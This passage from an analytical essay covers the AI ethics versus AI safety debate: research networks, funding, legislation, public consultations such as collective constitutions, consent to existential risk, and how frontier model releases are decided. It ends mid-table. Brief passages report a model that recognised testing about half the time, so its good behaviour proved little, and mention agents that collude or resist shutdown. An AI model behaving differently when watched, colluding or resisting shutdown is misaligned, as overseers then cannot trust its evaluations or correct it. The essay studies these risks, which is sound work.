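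Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response partly to people's reluctance to think about death. They add that most people underestimate exponential growth and have experienced nothing comparable to an AI takeover. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. Around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about a loss of control, so a lack of stated concern does not explain the weak response.

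Google searches show a similar gap. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but even then they were rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. AI ethics did not obviously lose its audience either. In a group of five prominent researchers and critics and five organisations in the field, eight of the ten attracted more searches after existential risk reached the headlines in spring 2023 than in the preceding months. But interest in AI was growing generally, so searches for them might have risen faster without the competition.

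Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, and conclude that campaigners should begin with everyday harms. Public anger about chatbots' effects on children could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign might achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots. In that case, present harms would have distracted people from existential risk, which is the reverse of what critics of AI safety fear.

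### Who works with whom

The two large studies of the research literature measure how separate research on existential risk is from research on present harms. They do not measure whether people have left one field for the other, which one would expect to find if existential risk had drawn researchers away from present harms.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of their safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged to be mainly about either subject. They counted 2,874 papers as pure safety because they had only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 2,959 as pure ethics because they had only ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". The other 609 had both and counted as mixed. They classed each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

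They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, in which a tie joins two people who have written together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join people of the same kind. It came to 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. It looks impossible for the overall figure to be higher than both of the others, but a tie between the fields counts once in the overall total and also once in each field's own total. Out of every 100 ties, the percentages imply roughly the following:

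- 47 join two safety authors;
- 36 join two ethics authors;
- 17 join a safety author to an ethics author.

Of the 100 ties, 83 are within a field and 17 are between the two. Safety authors take part in 64 ties, and 47 of these (about 73%) are with other safety authors. Ethics authors take part in 53, and 36 of these (about 68%) are with other ethics authors.

The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation leaves out ties with mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The 83.1% figure therefore describes collaboration among people whose papers all fall on one side, and does not mean that four in five of all collaborations stay within one field. The keywords, however, could overstate the overlap between the fields. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so an author could count as mixed without ever having thought about the other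 field.

If the pure authors had chosen their partners without regard to field, about 51 of the 100 ties would still have stayed within one field. The actual figure was 83, and Roytburg and Miller's statistical tests confirm that the difference is not due to chance. But they did not compare it with other pairs of specialisms. Researchers in computer vision and machine translation may work together just as rarely without being rivals.

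Their other prominent result is that a small share of researchers provides most of the links between the two fields. In their abstract, they report that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections, but the underlying figures are about authors. A safety researcher can be linked to an ethics researcher by the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The 5% of authors with the most ties appear on 88.1% of these chains.

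This is less fragile than it sounds. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people who write with a great many others, whatever their field. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

The divide also looks less dramatic when measured by the distances between researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field are connected, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

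### How papers treat the other field

People can read and answer work by researchers they never write with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore examined what papers do with the other field's ideas. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Counting scores below 3 as low, they sorted the papers into four modes:

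| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 | 6 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 | 38 |
| Disengagement | low | low | 95.4% of papers in both fields together | |

In radical confrontation, authors try to discredit the other side. Some ethics papers, for instance, argue that people who fear loss of control attribute abilities to AI that deployed systems often lack. In compartmentalised coexistence, authors set the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. In critical bridging, they state the disagreements openly and look for problems both sides can work on.

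Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers more often coexist with it or try to bridge the two. This does not show that safety researchers are more generous, because a researcher who thinks the other field gets too much attention has more reason to attack it than one who is content with the present balance. Confrontation is also rare on both sides. Some of the 26 confrontational ethics papers argue that attention to existential risk obscures present harms, so this distraction argument appears in at most 1.5% of the collection's ethics papers. It is much more prominent in newspapers and on social media, which the collection leaves out.

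Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect refusal. An author who avoids the dispute gets the same low score as one who is writing about a technical problem, such as a theorem about fairness, and has no reason to mention it. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

Using a language model to classify the papers adds more uncertainty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly weak. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the increase partly reflects how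 persuasive the model's explanations were.

The check covered every paper that the model had first placed in one of the rare modes, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had classed as disengaged. If just 1% of all the papers classed as disengaged belonged in the rare modes instead, those modes would gain about 34 papers, more than the number now classed as confrontation. An error of that size wouldn't change the overall picture, but it might change comparisons between groups of 20 or 30 papers.

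### Problems on which both fields could work

The papers that do engage with the other field mostly discuss values, such as whose preferences an AI system should follow. They leave engineering aside. About a fifth of disengaged papers study how to make models robust, for instance against deliberate attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second language model to group the arguments in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, and from the results they propose five problems for joint work:

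1. **What tests of AI systems establish.** About three-quarters of these papers, in both fields, ask what would make a claim about safety believable. Ethics researchers complain that benchmarks do not define what they measure. Safety researchers find that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may only be detecting the word "not".
2. **How safeguards interfere with each other.** Some methods that reduce toxic language also bias a model against marginalised groups. Researchers could map such conflicts and find out who bears the harm.
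3. **Openly released models.** Safety researchers study misuse and ethics researchers study who controls a model and who can afford it, but there is little technical work that deals with both.
4. **The behaviour of many AI systems together.** Agents that are safe individually may collude, or may all fail in the same way because they share components. Only six of the papers discuss this.
5. **Public oversight of the race between developers.** Of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, 13 discuss what public oversight needs in order to work, such as audits that are independent of the companies. Only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics does, which is odd given how much ethics researchers have written about auditing.

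Nobody independently checked this second model's work, so the list is better read as sensible suggestions than as a measurement of where the fields are closest. Money spent on these problems would serve both concerns, but such work is scarce. Of more than 3,500 papers, 59 bridge the two fields.

Neither study shows whether work on existential risk has drawn researchers away from work on present harms. The lack of collaboration could occur whether the two fields compete fiercely for jobs and grants or recruit different people and rarely compete. The near-equal numbers of safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection don't answer the question either, because the conferences they chose include two devoted to ethics. A proper test would follow individual researchers over time and include students who might have joined one field but chose the other.

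### Money

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be one of the main causes of confrontation between the fields, but they did not study it. Most of the available evidence comes from individual grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, an increase from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The same month it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms from AI, without saying by when.

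These grants contradict the most alarming prediction, that funders would abandon AI ethics once existential risk became respectable. They provide little evidence about milder forms of the claim. Foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 awards may have been decided before the headlines. ChatGPT had also made every kind of work on AI more attractive to donors, and the League might have received even more without the news coverage of extinction.

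Whether one field displaces the other also depends on the funder. The Ford Foundation funds social justice and was never likely to fund work on superintelligence. Displacement is more likely at institutions that might support either field, such as government research councils, universities and AI companies. A company with money for ten new researchers could easily hire eight to work on loss of control and two on fairness. Outsiders would see a larger safety team but could not know what the company would have done otherwise.

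The evidence lacks a record of total spending on each field, by funder and year, from before 2023 to the present. Compiling one would involve awkward decisions, such as whether to count research on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) as safety, ethics or ordinary computer security.

### Legislation

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is evidence against the idea that existential risk pushes present harms out of policy. The order set rules on sharing safety test results and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that hypothetical dangers were drawing legislative attention away from existing harms, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its provisions on both kinds of harm.

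The European Union's AI Act followed a similar course. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already covered AI in hiring and in decisions about public benefits. During later negotiations, legislators kept those rules and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. They also required public bodies to assess how certain systems affect fundamental rights. American states have passed laws on both concerns. Colorado's 2024 law addresses discrimination by AI systems, and California's 2025 law addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models.

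The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise wider harms, but thought national governments and other international processes could handle them best. An international meeting has good reason to concentrate on dangers that no country can deal with alone. But the wider harms will be neglected if other bodies don't act on them, and the summit's agenda doesn't show whether they did.

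Roytburg and Miller think the split between the fields has spread to international policy. They say major reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophe. They give these as examples and do not measure how much space such documents devote to each concern.

Counting laws would not be enough to show whether one concern distracts legislators from the other. A legislature can pass a law against discrimination by algorithms but give the regulator no money to enforce it, or spend so much time on frontier models that it never returns to a weak clause on hiring. To detect such distraction, researchers would need data on committee time, amendments and enforcement budgets, which nobody appears to have collected for AI.

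### Tests of the remaining claims

The evidence contradicts the strong forms of the distraction hypothesis. A few headlines about extinction do not make the public indifferent to present harms, and neither funders nor legislators dropped those harms after 2023. No one has tested whether attention to existential risk has reduced the share of money, research careers, news coverage or legislative time that present harms receive. Critics of AI safety can reasonably suspect that it has, but the evidence does not establish this, nor does it establish their opponents' claim that the two concerns never compete.

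Researchers could test whether the two concerns compete for public attention by repeating the Zurich experiment with a fixed donation. After reading the headlines, participants would divide real money among a group that fights algorithmic discrimination, a group that works on AI catastrophe and several unrelated charities. The concerns would be competing if the catastrophe group gained at the expense of the discrimination group, but not if it gained at the expense of the unrelated charities. Researchers should also show people headlines over several weeks, since one reading may have no lasting effect.

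To study news coverage, researchers could use events that newsrooms did not expect, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. They could count stories about AI bias, surveillance and working conditions in the weeks before and after, and compare newspapers that covered the resignation heavily with those that hardly mentioned it. The comparison would be imperfect, because the newspapers that covered it heavily may differ in other ways, and much other AI news appeared that month.

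Funders' records would allow a similar comparison. Suppose some funders began to support work on existential risk in 2023, and the share of their AI grants going to present harms fell from 10% to 7%. Suppose the share fell from 10% to 9% among similar funders that did not take up existential risk. The second group's fall is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so taking up existential risk would account for a fall of about two percentage points, not three. This only works if both groups were following the same trend beforehand, so the records would have to go back several years.

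Whether the two concerns compete is hardest to test in legislation, because there are few legislatures and each has its own politics. Researchers could run an experiment with legislative staff. Some would read a briefing on existential risk, others a briefing of the same length on an unrelated subject, and all would then choose three topics for committee hearings from a list of ten. Staff may choose differently in a survey than when lobbyists are calling, so researchers would also have to count the hearings that committees actually hold.

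## Who should have a say in AI development

A few people rank AI ethics and existential risk for everybody else when a company divides new research posts between fairness and loss of control, or when a committee picks one AI harm for its hearings. Many researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety want more people to take part in such decisions, but for different reasons. They also mean different things by a "say", from receiving notice of a decision to holding a veto over it.

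### Kinds and degrees of participation

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the word for four different aims:

- wider use, so that more people can afford and operate AI tools;
- wider participation in design and development, as when more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages;
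- wider sharing of profits, for instance through taxes, or through a "Windfall Clause" that would bind a company to donate part of its profits once they passed something like 1% of the world's economic output;
- democratic governance, in which the public influences decisions about how companies develop, share and use AI.

These aims can conflict. An AI system for discovering drugs mainly benefits pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to find new toxins. Voters might let only a few licensed laboratories run the system and make the resulting medicines available to everyone, which would make governance more democratic while restricting use. Because wider access can do good or harm, Seger and colleagues give governance the main role, and they think the people affected should judge how much access is desirable. But such judgements can come too late. Meta gave the weights of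 its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later.

How much power participants get is a separate matter. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. For example, a city that wants software to flag suspicious benefit claims can inform claimants of its plan, or consult them without having to follow their advice. It can let them decide by giving them most of the seats on the board that writes the contract. It can also give them a veto, which would let them stop the software but not design a replacement. This power is narrower, but it may matter more to someone who fears serious harm.

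Companies have mostly let people use AI widely but given them little power over its development. Millions of people talk to chatbots without a vote on how developers train them. Companies do learn from these conversations, and Seger and colleagues list such feedback among the reasons for releasing a tool widely, but the companies choose what to learn. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a set of milestones, called "Democracy Levels", for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions about AI are.

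### People who know the harm

AI ethics researchers usually start from people whom AI systems have already harmed. A woman who loses her benefits because software misread her irregular wages knows things the developers do not, such as how long an appeal takes and which documents the office refuses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that the people a language model harms most are well placed to recognise the harm, and that whether a sentence is toxic or biased depends partly on who reads it and in what setting.

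Another argument for giving affected people a say is that institutions owe it to them. Even if the developers had foreseen every error, the woman would still be entitled to challenge a decision about her own income. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wanted people in her position to have a say, including migrants at automated borders and gig workers.

An institution can learn most of what a benefits claimant knows by consulting her. Her claim to challenge a decision requires more than consultation, because somebody must be able to overturn the decision. Neither her knowledge nor this claim is much of an argument for giving her a say over dangers that nobody has experienced. She has no special knowledge of whether an AI agent would resist being switched off, although she would die with everyone else if such resistance led to extinction.

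### Consent to a risk of death

The argument from existential risk is that AI development exposes people to a danger they have not agreed to. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head wrongs the stranger even if the gun does not fire, and offering to share the prize money afterwards does not change that. If people inside the leading companies think their industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, the companies should not continue without the agreement of those at risk.

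Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, applies this argument to AI safety researchers as well. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an October 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, she objects to two of Yudkowsky's older ideas. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He also discussed a "pivotal act", in which one group would use a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Elmore calls such a plan a coup. Shapira replies that the first idea already takes account of consent and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got further along.

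In replying, Shapira confuses a prediction of consent with consent itself. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Humanity can also be asked, though this is much harder than asking one patient.

Taken literally, however, the consent argument forbids far too much. Drivers, airlines and chemical plants all expose people to some risk of death without asking each of them. If every person had a veto, one objector could stop the electricity grid. Delaying AI would also harm people without their consent if AI would have cured their diseases. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more workable test, under which a society may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly passes because nearly everyone benefits from it, the law limits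 how people drive, insurers compensate victims, and voters can change the rules. The race to build superintelligence does much worse because nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction and very few people chose the terms.

The size of the risk matters as well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial risk, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have to bear it in society's interest, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is equivalent to at least 1% a year, a hundred times the upper limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by the end of the century comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the upper limit but fifty times the broadly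 acceptable level.

These limits are for risks to one person, and there are good reasons to set stricter limits on the risk of killing everyone at once. So even on the sceptics' figures, a company that imposed this risk in an ordinary industry would have to satisfy a regulator that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The consent argument therefore supports a public decision by an authority that can refuse, and does not require everyone to agree individually.

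### People outside the electorate

No national authority can accept the danger of AI development on behalf of everyone at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to accept it would leave out the other 96%.

Future people cannot vote either, so someone now alive has to represent them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales. The Commissioner can review what public bodies do and recommend changes, but cannot block a decision. One reason to limit such a role is that future people cannot dismiss a bad representative. They most need representation when a policy would benefit people now alive but harm their descendants, such as permanent surveillance that makes today's voters feel safe.

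*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) describes two kinds of injustice affecting countries without AI companies. The first is cultural imposition, in which rules and technology made elsewhere shape how people live. The paper cites African scholars who fear that chatbots with a gendered persona could bring new expectations of women into African communities, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights. The second is hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for cases where part of a group's experience is missing from shared understanding because the group is marginalized. For example, if the people who define "harm" all work in rich countries, regulations may have no term for a harm that is common in Malawi.

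Gwagwa and Mollema object that people have no practical way to refuse Western values once AI systems become unavoidable and local alternatives cost too much to build. They do not say that the values themselves are bad. They want countries to agree on which benefits and harms matter most, and then on how to coordinate and which standards are essential. An international forum would let smaller countries pool their interests when they negotiate with powerful states and companies.

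One problem with requiring consensus is that it gives every state a veto, including the United States and China. Another is that an authoritarian government may speak for citizens it spies on. Gwagwa and Mollema also argue that even what counts as a worst case depends on culture, because people compare AI with their own idea of intelligence. This is plausible for a digital companion that tells its user how to live, but much less so for human extinction, which no culture welcomes.

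### Attempts to ask the public

The best-documented exercise by an AI company took place in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, Anthropic asked members of the public to write an alternative. Huang and colleagues describe how it worked:

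1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. The participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, using the online platform Polis. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements.
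4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723.
6. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and compared the two.

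*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication in step 4 partly answers the objection. Suppose 95% of a group with two-thirds of the participants like a statement, but only half of the smaller group do. Overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, below the 0.723 needed to pass. Since no share can exceed 1, passing requires at least 72% support in both groups. But the software groups people by how they vote, so a minority spread across both groups has no such protection. If a tenth of each group opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.81 and pass. The sample was also not balanced by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it.

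The researchers also excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because their answers had caused problems in a pilot. This left out people who could still lose their jobs to chatbots, at a time when only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT.

The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Participants might therefore vote a principle into the constitution and see little change in the model.

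The exercise did slightly affect Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one new principle, on respect for disability rights, from this research. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote after seeking comments from outside experts.

Other exercises have reached more countries. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States into online discussions about chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project now runs regular Global Dialogues, each with roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Neither gives participants any power over a company. In early 2024 Belgium's government convened 60 people, mostly new to the subject, for three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union. Unlike survey respondents, they had time to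 question experts and change their minds, but EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

OpenAI's August 2025 exercise had a clearer effect. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, then compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how the models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed with it, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decisions. None of these exercises let participants decide whether a company should train a more capable model, which is the decision that matters most to people who fear extinction.

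### What the polls asked

Pollsters can ask far more people that larger question, but respondents answer within seconds and the wording affects the result. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked Americans to choose between safety and speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans about superhuman AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed people in Britain, and the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries.

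| Poll, published in 2025 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | Should developers build superhuman AI, and on what conditions? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
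| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, Britain | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| Pew, 25 countries | Do you trust the EU, the United States or China to regulate AI effectively? | Median trust: 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States, 27% for China |

Gallup's result is the most informative about regulation because respondents had to weigh rules against delay. But they did not have to say how much delay they would accept, and the rules covered data security as well as dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who want proof of safety first with people who never want superhuman AI. Hardly anyone would object to proof of safety in the abstract, and respondents might have answered differently if told that it could take decades.

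Public opinion seems to have stayed on the same side in 2026. In October, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, thought AI was moving too fast. Unease about speed does not amount to support for any particular law.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, concluded from polls that people want AI regulated but do not trust their governments to do it, except in the EU. His conclusion fits the United States better than most other countries. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, but in the median country a majority trusted theirs.

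In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) thinks the main obstacle is that most people do not care enough. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want more careful development, but few people treat it as a top priority, so politicians risk little by ignoring them. He expects future incidents to change this quickly. That would make governments more responsive, but people would be forming their views while alarmed, which would make it harder to weigh the details of a law.

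### Participation as cover and as unpaid work

Some of the sharpest criticism of participation comes from AI ethics researchers who support it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people so that it can claim their approval. They point out that machine learning already depends on participation, much of it badly paid or unnoticed, such as labelling images for pennies or helping to train systems by using a website. Huang and colleagues concede a similar problem with language models, which developers train on the writing of people who have no influence over the result. Asking such people for more of their time, without giving them power or pay, would add to the problem.

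In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can co-opt participation, but they describe a better arrangement. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community to record spoken Māori and used the recordings to build speech recognition. The community wanted the tool, and its own organisation built it and kept control of the data.

Anthropic's public constitution falls well short of that standard because the company defined the task and could ignore the result, but it was still better than no consultation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that the public can read and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of the crowdworkers who rate a model's answers. A published list of principles also makes it easier to notice when a company departs from what the public asked for. The charge of participation-washing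 is most serious when a company presents a consultation about how a chatbot should behave as public approval of everything else it does.

### Cremer and Kemp's challenge to existential-risk research

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a comparable complaint about their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that the most influential work on existential risk relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and the view that people should maximise total welfare. Few people hold these views, but the views affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity's purpose is to settle the galaxy may regard a contented, low-technology future as a disaster on the scale of extinction.

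Cremer and Kemp worried that this narrow outlook could itself be dangerous. Experts who believe everything is at stake may recommend mass surveillance or emergency powers, and a government could misuse either. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to bring in more disciplines and values, and to leave decisions about acceptable risk to democratic processes. After publication, they said some colleagues had urged them not to publish the paper, partly for fear of losing funders. If so, the field's assumptions were receiving less criticism because it depended on a few donors.

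Cremer and Kemp's argument is strongest on questions of value, because expertise in machine learning does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk to people alive today a utopia would justify. It is weaker on questions of fact, since a vote cannot settle whether a training method produces deceptive models. A wider group might notice dangers that specialists miss, but it might also be worse at judging technical evidence, and Cremer and Kemp did not test which effect would be larger.

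The AI safety movement still had a narrow base in 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It argues that the movement may not get what it wants without broader support.

### Speed, secrecy and the fear of a crowd

Others who worry about existential risk think wider involvement would make a catastrophe more likely. A citizens' assembly needs months to hear evidence, and a laboratory may release several models in that time. Some evidence is unsafe to publish, such as the prompts that make a model help with a biological weapon. People who have never used an AI agent will also find it hard to judge whether a test of one is any good.

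Existing institutions offer partial answers to these problems. Lay jurors decide murder cases after experts explain the forensic evidence, and parliamentary committees take secret testimony on intelligence. An assembly could also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and leave specialists to judge whether a given model exceeds it, so that it would not need to approve each model itself. That would separate the value judgment from the technical one, although the specialists would still have a good deal of power over the outcome.

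Political backlash is hard to plan for. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei blames sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for polarising the issue and producing gridlock. He thinks some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. His company benefits when the debate stays among experts, many of whom work for companies like his. But the danger he describes is real, because once one party adopts a cause, the other tends to oppose it whatever the evidence.

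A related dispute among campaigners peaked in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Scott Alexander distinguishes two ways of surviving. People could agree on a global pause, which requires public awareness and educated politicians. Or the race could continue, and safety would depend on companies that take alignment seriously. Alexander fears that telling companies to stop unilaterally, and their employees to quit, would undermine the second plan in order to improve the odds of the first. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks public resignations from the laboratories obviously work. Their dispute about which tactics would succeed does not settle whether the public is entitled to know.

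Public anger can also turn violent. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Campaigners have reason to be careful about what they say, but the attack is a poor reason to exclude the public from decisions about AI, because people with no lawful way to influence a decision have less reason to obey the law.

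Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), she writes that some people treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" whose awakening could have wildly different results. She also expects badly designed regulation mostly to slow AI down by accident, which would do little harm compared with regulating too weakly, and this supports her view of public involvement.

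This argument is persuasive if the likely error is delay. But the public could also demand that its own country win the race, and a frightened legislature might hand dangerous systems to the military. Polls suggest that most Americans currently lean toward caution, so Grace is probably right for now. Leaving people out until they force their way in is also risky. In *robo's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong user robo complained that people worried about AI had no plan for the day when 40% of the population agreed with them. If campaigners have no plan, politicians may respond to sudden alarm with whatever bill is available.

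### Who decides in late 2026

Companies currently decide when to train and release frontier models, under pressure from their rivals. Rodriguez gives GPT-6 Astra as an example. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. They told OpenAI they could not establish whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI may also relax its own safeguards, under rules it adopted in 2025, if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

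On the same scale used for benefit claimants, the testers in this case were consulted but had no veto. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to a closer arrangement, embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company, where they can examine models and safeguards before a release. They could find problems that a visitor with a few days' access would miss. How much this changes depends on details that companies can easily leave vague, such as whether the evaluators can publish without permission, who pays them, and what happens if they oppose a release.

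Publishing evaluations is already difficult. In November, 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice on large-scale risks, discussed a redacted report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Redactions may protect dangerous details or trade secrets, and readers cannot tell which. The same month, 80,000 Hours accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of imposing new clauses that gag their staff. If the accusation is accurate, evaluators may become one of the few independent sources on what happens inside the companies, so it matters more that they can speak.

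Governments could overrule the companies but seldom do. Wiblin argues that the American government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the necessary chips come from a handful of factories. He probably understates how hard it would be to detect secret or foreign projects. Still, a government has courts, inspectors and a claim to represent the people at risk, which no company has. But most of the world's population cannot vote in American elections and depends on whatever its own governments can negotiate.

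In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to summarise the evidence each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions, and neither covers military AI. A country such as Kenya can use the Dialogue to question the United States and China about frontier models, but it has no power to stop a company in either country from training one.

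## What limits should apply to AI systems and their developers

Whoever has the authority to limit AI must also decide what triggers the limit. A law can forbid a use, such as scanning faces in the street. It can impose duties once a developer uses a certain amount of computation to train a model, or once tests show that the model can do something dangerous. Or it can let developers build what they like and make them pay for any harm that results.

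| Trigger | Example | Main supporters | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | EU ban on reading employees' emotions | AI ethics | Ignores how developers made the system, and misses harm nobody intended |
| Training computation | EU duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | AI safety | The same ability needs less computation each year |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | AI safety | Tests can miss an ability, and developers often set the tests |
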